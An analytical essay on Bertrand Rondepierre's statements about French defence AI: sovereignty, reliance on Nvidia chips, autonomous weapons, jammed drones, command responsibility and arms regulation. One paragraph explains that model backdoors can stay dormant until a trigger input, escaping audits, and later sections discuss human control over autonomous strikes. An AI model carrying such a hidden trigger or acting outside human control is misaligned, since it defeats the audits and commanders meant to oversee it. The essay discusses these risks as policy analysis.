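Rondepierre explained his views on these subjects at the National Assembly hearing of 29 January 2025 and in his interview with the French Ministry of Armed Forces. The interview is older than the date on the ministry's English web page, 5 September 2025. The French text appeared in *Hors-série 2025*, a special issue of the ministry's magazine Esprit défense. He probably gave the interview in 2024, because he describes the Asgard supercomputer as still to come. He was a serving official both times, and much of the weapons policy he discussed is not his to decide.

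### Sovereignty as skill

Rondepierre considers a state sovereign in AI if it employs people who understand the technology well enough to develop it. He told the French Ministry of Armed Forces that it was "not realistic to want to produce everything ourselves". He thinks France should start by mastering existing technologies, so that its own engineers could do the work if it lost access to some of those technologies.

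He gave deputies the example of open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to download and adapt. He said the ministry still had to rely on partnerships and on technologies that foreign companies controlled, but that its growing expertise should let it act alone if open models disappeared. No company can recall copies the ministry has already downloaded, so France would mainly lose newer versions. It would then have to improve its old copies, train new models or turn to a French supplier such as Mistral AI. The example supports his definition because the first two options require the kind of staff he is hiring.

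In-house experts also inspect tools the ministry brings in from outside. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Rondepierre said AMIAD audited these tools for security and "alignment" (roughly, whether a system behaves as its users intend) to know precisely what was inside them. That overstates what an audit can show. In their July 2026 report, *Rapport d'information sur les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc warned that nobody could rule out "backdoors" in models whose development or supply chain France did not fully control. A backdoor can stay inactive until a particular input triggers it, so auditors who do not know the trigger may test a model at length and miss it. The audits are still worth doing, but they can only reduce the risk.

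Rondepierre called nuclear deterrence the ultimate example of a use that stays in the hands of the state. He said AI for deterrence required a capability inside the ministry, but did not say what the AI would do. He called the wider hiring effort "ré-arsenalisation", which recalls the arsenals where the French state once made its own weapons.

If sovereignty depends on people, staff numbers are a rough measure of progress. AMIAD had 202 staff in March 2026, including 29 researchers, according to Le Gleut and colleagues. It had grown by about seven people a month since January 2025. At that pace it would reach 300 in the spring of 2027, a few months later than planned.

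Rondepierre also said in the interview that France was "very clearly in the lead" in Europe. He had just explained that countries revealed too little about their military AI to allow firm comparisons, so his claim is better read as a statement of ambition.

### Dependence on American chips

Skilled people still need computers, and France cannot make the processors. Rondepierre had acknowledged Nvidia's near-monopoly to the deputies. He added that even if a French or European company offered an alternative, the ministry would have to work out how to use it, because software and hardware were so closely tied.

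*France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that France fully controls the operation of Asgard despite its American hardware. It concludes that France might achieve operational autonomy for its forces, but that full technological independence remains unlikely.

Rondepierre's argument holds despite this dependence, but only for a limited time. If the United States stopped selling processors to France, the ones already at Suresnes would keep working, and AMIAD's engineers could go on training and adapting models. But by his own account, such a machine becomes obsolete within a few years. His fallback would get France through a short crisis, but in a long break with Washington, France would fall further behind countries that could still buy new chips, however many experts it employed.

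Rondepierre said in the interview that a country could set its ambition for sovereignty very low or very high, and he told deputies that defence AI would need a European dimension, at least in industry. The ministry has since gone further. In June 2026 it declared defence AI an essential security interest and said it had to ensure complete control of the technology's life cycle, from design to deployment, according to the text on the AASSDN site. That is hard to reconcile with imported processors, unless the ministry's definition of the life cycle excludes the production of hardware.

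### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Aurélien Saintoul asked at the hearing about international negotiations on "killer robots". Rondepierre replied that AMIAD did not develop that kind of technology, but had to study it because adversaries might use it. Five weeks later, the minister gave the agency its project for autonomous robots that work in packs.

Whether this contradicts his answer depends on the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), from the ministry's advisory ethics committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense), defines it as a weapon whose programming lets it change its operating rules beyond the limits first set for it, and then calculate a decision to act without a commander assessing the situation. France rejects such weapons but accepts lethal weapons with autonomous functions that remain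 under human control. A pack of robots with fixed rules could fall into the accepted category.

The Pendragon project comes close to the limit on autonomous weapons. It is meant to combine about 20 ground and air machines in an experimental combat unit by 2027. AMIAD told the senators in writing that the system would reason about tactics autonomously, reassess that reasoning in real time and eventually propose tactics unlike any in current doctrine. It is unclear who would authorise the unit to fire.

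### The jammed drone

Rondepierre described two ways for a commander to control an armed drone. In the first, the drone sends back pictures, someone identifies the target, and the commander decides whether to approve firing. This requires a working radio link. If the enemy cuts the link during the final approach, the commander cannot approve the strike, and Rondepierre told deputies that jamming in Ukraine was almost permanent.

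In his second method, the commander makes the decision before launch by giving the drone a clear order about when it may fire and how it must behave. Le Gleut and colleagues list the kinds of limits such an order would contain: the objective, the rules of engagement, an area and a period of time. After the drone takes off and loses contact, its software compares what the sensors detect with the conditions in the order, and the drone either strikes or holds fire.

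The less specific an order is, the more the commander delegates to the software. If an operator has already picked out a particular tank, the drone only has to reach it, much like a "fire-and-forget" missile, which follows its target after launch without further instructions. If the order is to strike any tank within a certain area, the software has to identify the tanks, and a bus full of civilians may have pulled up beside one since the launch.

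The senators used fire-and-forget missiles as evidence that weapons of the type France accepts already exist. Cédric Perrin, who chairs their committee, questioned the comparison, pointing out that a remotely operated munition can turn back and choose its target, whereas a missile's target is fixed from the start. Rondepierre did not say which case he meant. In the interview he spoke only of a drone reaching "its target", but his phrase to the deputies, an order on the conditions for firing, covers both cases.

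The usual terms, "in the loop" and "on the loop", do not help much here. A human who approves each use of force is "in the loop", and one who supervises a weapon that can act alone is "on the loop". Le Gleut and colleagues place weapons with preset conditions "on the loop", but by their fuller definition the operator must also be able to interrupt the weapon. Jamming that blocks an approval will usually also block an order to stop.

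In *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)*, the deputy Pierre Pribetich (2026) uses another common label, "out of the loop", for a weapon that acts without human intervention during its mission. This label describes the jammed drone more accurately. The lack of human intervention does not make the strike unlawful, but the original order has to cover everything that might go wrong, including when the drone should abort.

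### Who answers for the strike

Rondepierre insisted that the command remains responsible with either method. He therefore called it an absolute imperative for AMIAD to give commanders the means to exercise that responsibility, even though no regulation required it. He said he would have failed in his mission if the agency did not do so, but he did not describe those means in detail. He also said nobody in the ministry would accept a tool that commanders could not control.

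*Tuer sans décider*, a 2026 essay in the online review La Grande Conversation, argues that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible. Rules on the use of force assume that someone decides and can be held to account. A machine can't be punished, deterred or reformed, so if no human approves the shot, the existing rules no longer apply to anyone.

Rondepierre has a partial answer, since in his example the commander who set the conditions did make a decision. The difficult case is a strike that follows the order exactly and kills people the commander would have spared. Blaming the commander is fair only if that outcome was foreseeable, so Rondepierre's position depends on how predictable the weapon is.

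Rondepierre told deputies that it was an illusion to think the technology was escaping its makers' control, and that the engineers in charge knew "très exactement" ("very exactly") what effects their system would have. Le Gleut and colleagues disagree, warning that AI systems can behave in ways that are hard to anticipate and make errors whose causes are not immediately clear. Developers of general-purpose AI models have also been surprised by their own models' behaviour in tests.

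Rondepierre was speaking of systems built for the ministry, which often have narrower tasks than general-purpose models and are easier to test. His claim is still too strong, and it is becoming harder to defend by pointing to narrow tasks because the forces now use Mistral's technology to help control the Pendragon robots.

### When the decision cycle shrinks

Armies often describe combat decisions as an OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. At the hearing, the deputy Catherine Hervieu said that Israeli operators examined AI-suggested targets only very briefly before ordering strikes. Rondepierre declined to comment on international events, but said that one purpose of AI was to shorten the loop and that humans could no longer keep up if its length approached zero.

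He denied that this was inevitable. He argued that people choose how much room to leave for human judgement when they design and deploy the tools, and that AMIAD worked with the forces so that they could always take meaningful decisions. He is right about the engineering, since a designer can require a pause or an approval, but it is less certain that an army would keep the pause once it was losing.

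Pribetich expects states to delegate more decisions to machines to preserve their advantage, until human approval becomes a formality and control largely theoretical. Laure de Roucy Rochegonde (2026), a researcher at the French international relations institute Ifri, also sees many efforts to do without humans on the battlefield, and cites the American Replicator programme, launched in 2023 to deploy thousands of autonomous systems. According to the senators, the ministry's ethics committee concluded in January 2025 that mass attacks would probably force armies to automate some functions further.

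The philosopher Marie-des-Neiges Ruffo de Calabre told Le Monde in an interview that the growing number of AI-targeted strikes in Iran and Gaza had already had serious consequences for the protection of civilians (Legros, 2026, *L'usage d'armes létales pilotées par l'IA*).

Rondepierre's own assumptions give the critics some support. He told deputies that he worked on the basis that everything people could imagine would happen, and that adversaries would not necessarily ask themselves the same ethical questions. If so, French designers can still keep humans involved, but doing so may put French forces at a disadvantage in battle. The disadvantage is small in intelligence analysis or logistics, where staff have time to think, but it could mean losing a ship when dozens of drones attack at once.

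### Proliferation and the case for new rules

Geneviève Darrieussecq, a deputy from the centrist Dem group, asked whether international regulation was possible and said it seemed rather illusory to her. Rondepierre replied that he personally was not certain more regulation was needed, though some of the international issues were beyond his competence.

He was more worried about proliferation. Anyone with basic knowledge could run powerful algorithms on a home computer, he said, and one motivated person could create a massive deepfake campaign. He also mentioned telephone and email scams. Unlike a nuclear programme, AI does not require mastering complex technology first, so governments would struggle to control the software itself. He thought any new rules would apply to how AI is used, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian AI.

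The AI Act is an imperfect example, because it also imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. It exempts military systems. When another deputy complained that European rules were holding back French drones, Rondepierre replied that he would need to check, but that defence had a special status in EU law and weapons were a matter for each state.

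Pribetich wants France and the EU to push for a binding treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. He considers this urgent because the mandate of the UN expert group discussing these weapons expires in 2026. He asks for "meaningful" human control over lethal force, while France prefers the term "appropriate", which it considers more practical.

Such a treaty would largely regulate what armies do with AI, so it is compatible with Rondepierre's belief that rules should cover uses. Proliferation is a good reason not to rely on controlling software, but it is not a reason for states to avoid agreeing on how they may use it to kill people. A better objection is that compliance would be hard to verify, because an army could make a weapon more autonomous with a software update that inspectors might never see.

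Pribetich recognises part of this problem. He finds the French distinction between acceptable and unacceptable weapons too formal, and expects states to build systems just below any threshold and cross it quickly in wartime. States could do the same under his treaty, though a public ban would at least make crossing the threshold more politically damaging.

The senators' position is closer to Rondepierre's. They recommended developing increasingly autonomous systems for defensive purposes without adding many new rules, because they feared such rules would leave France technologically behind. Their argument is based on military competition, and it would apply even if AI were as hard to spread as nuclear weapons.

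### Reviewing new weapons

Rondepierre also doubted the need for new rules because existing ones apply, including the duty to review whether a new weapon is lawful. He said AI changed the kind of evidence the state had to provide for this review, but did not think it called the review itself into question.

Reviewers can measure an artillery shell's blast and accuracy, and expect the next shell from the same factory to perform in much the same way. For target-recognition software, they would also need to know what images the engineers trained it on and how often it fails in smoke, snow or an unfamiliar city. Le Gleut and colleagues support Rondepierre on this because they found that an AI system's performance can change when conditions differ from those in training.

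But the senators also want regular evaluations throughout a system's life, and they distinguish algorithms that stay fixed in use from those that keep adapting. If a weapon keeps learning or receives a major update, an examination done before it enters service may soon be out of date. Villani's team had already suggested periodic reviews for such systems in 2018. Rondepierre's view that only the evidence changes therefore holds for fixed software, but systems that keep adapting also need a different review schedule.

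### The limits of his role in ethics

Rondepierre told deputies that AMIAD did not write the ministry's AI ethics principles. It worked with the ethics committee, which had visited the agency in 2024, and helped the forces put the principles into practice. He gave technical advice on international rules when ministries asked for it and left the negotiations to others. When Sébastien Saint-Pasteur asked whether the committee was adequate given how fast the technology was changing, Rondepierre said he was not sure it was his place to judge.

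This answer is proper for an official, but it understates his influence. Engineers decide much of what a commander sees on screen and how easily an operator can stop a weapon. An AMIAD unit called SANGRIA also assesses the risks of algorithms intended for defence systems, so the agency produces some of the evidence others will use to judge its work.

Rondepierre offered the deputies one way to check how the agency had applied its ethical principles. If they asked him about a particular system, he said, he could show them concrete proof. Some of that proof would probably be classified, so the committee might have to examine it behind closed doors.
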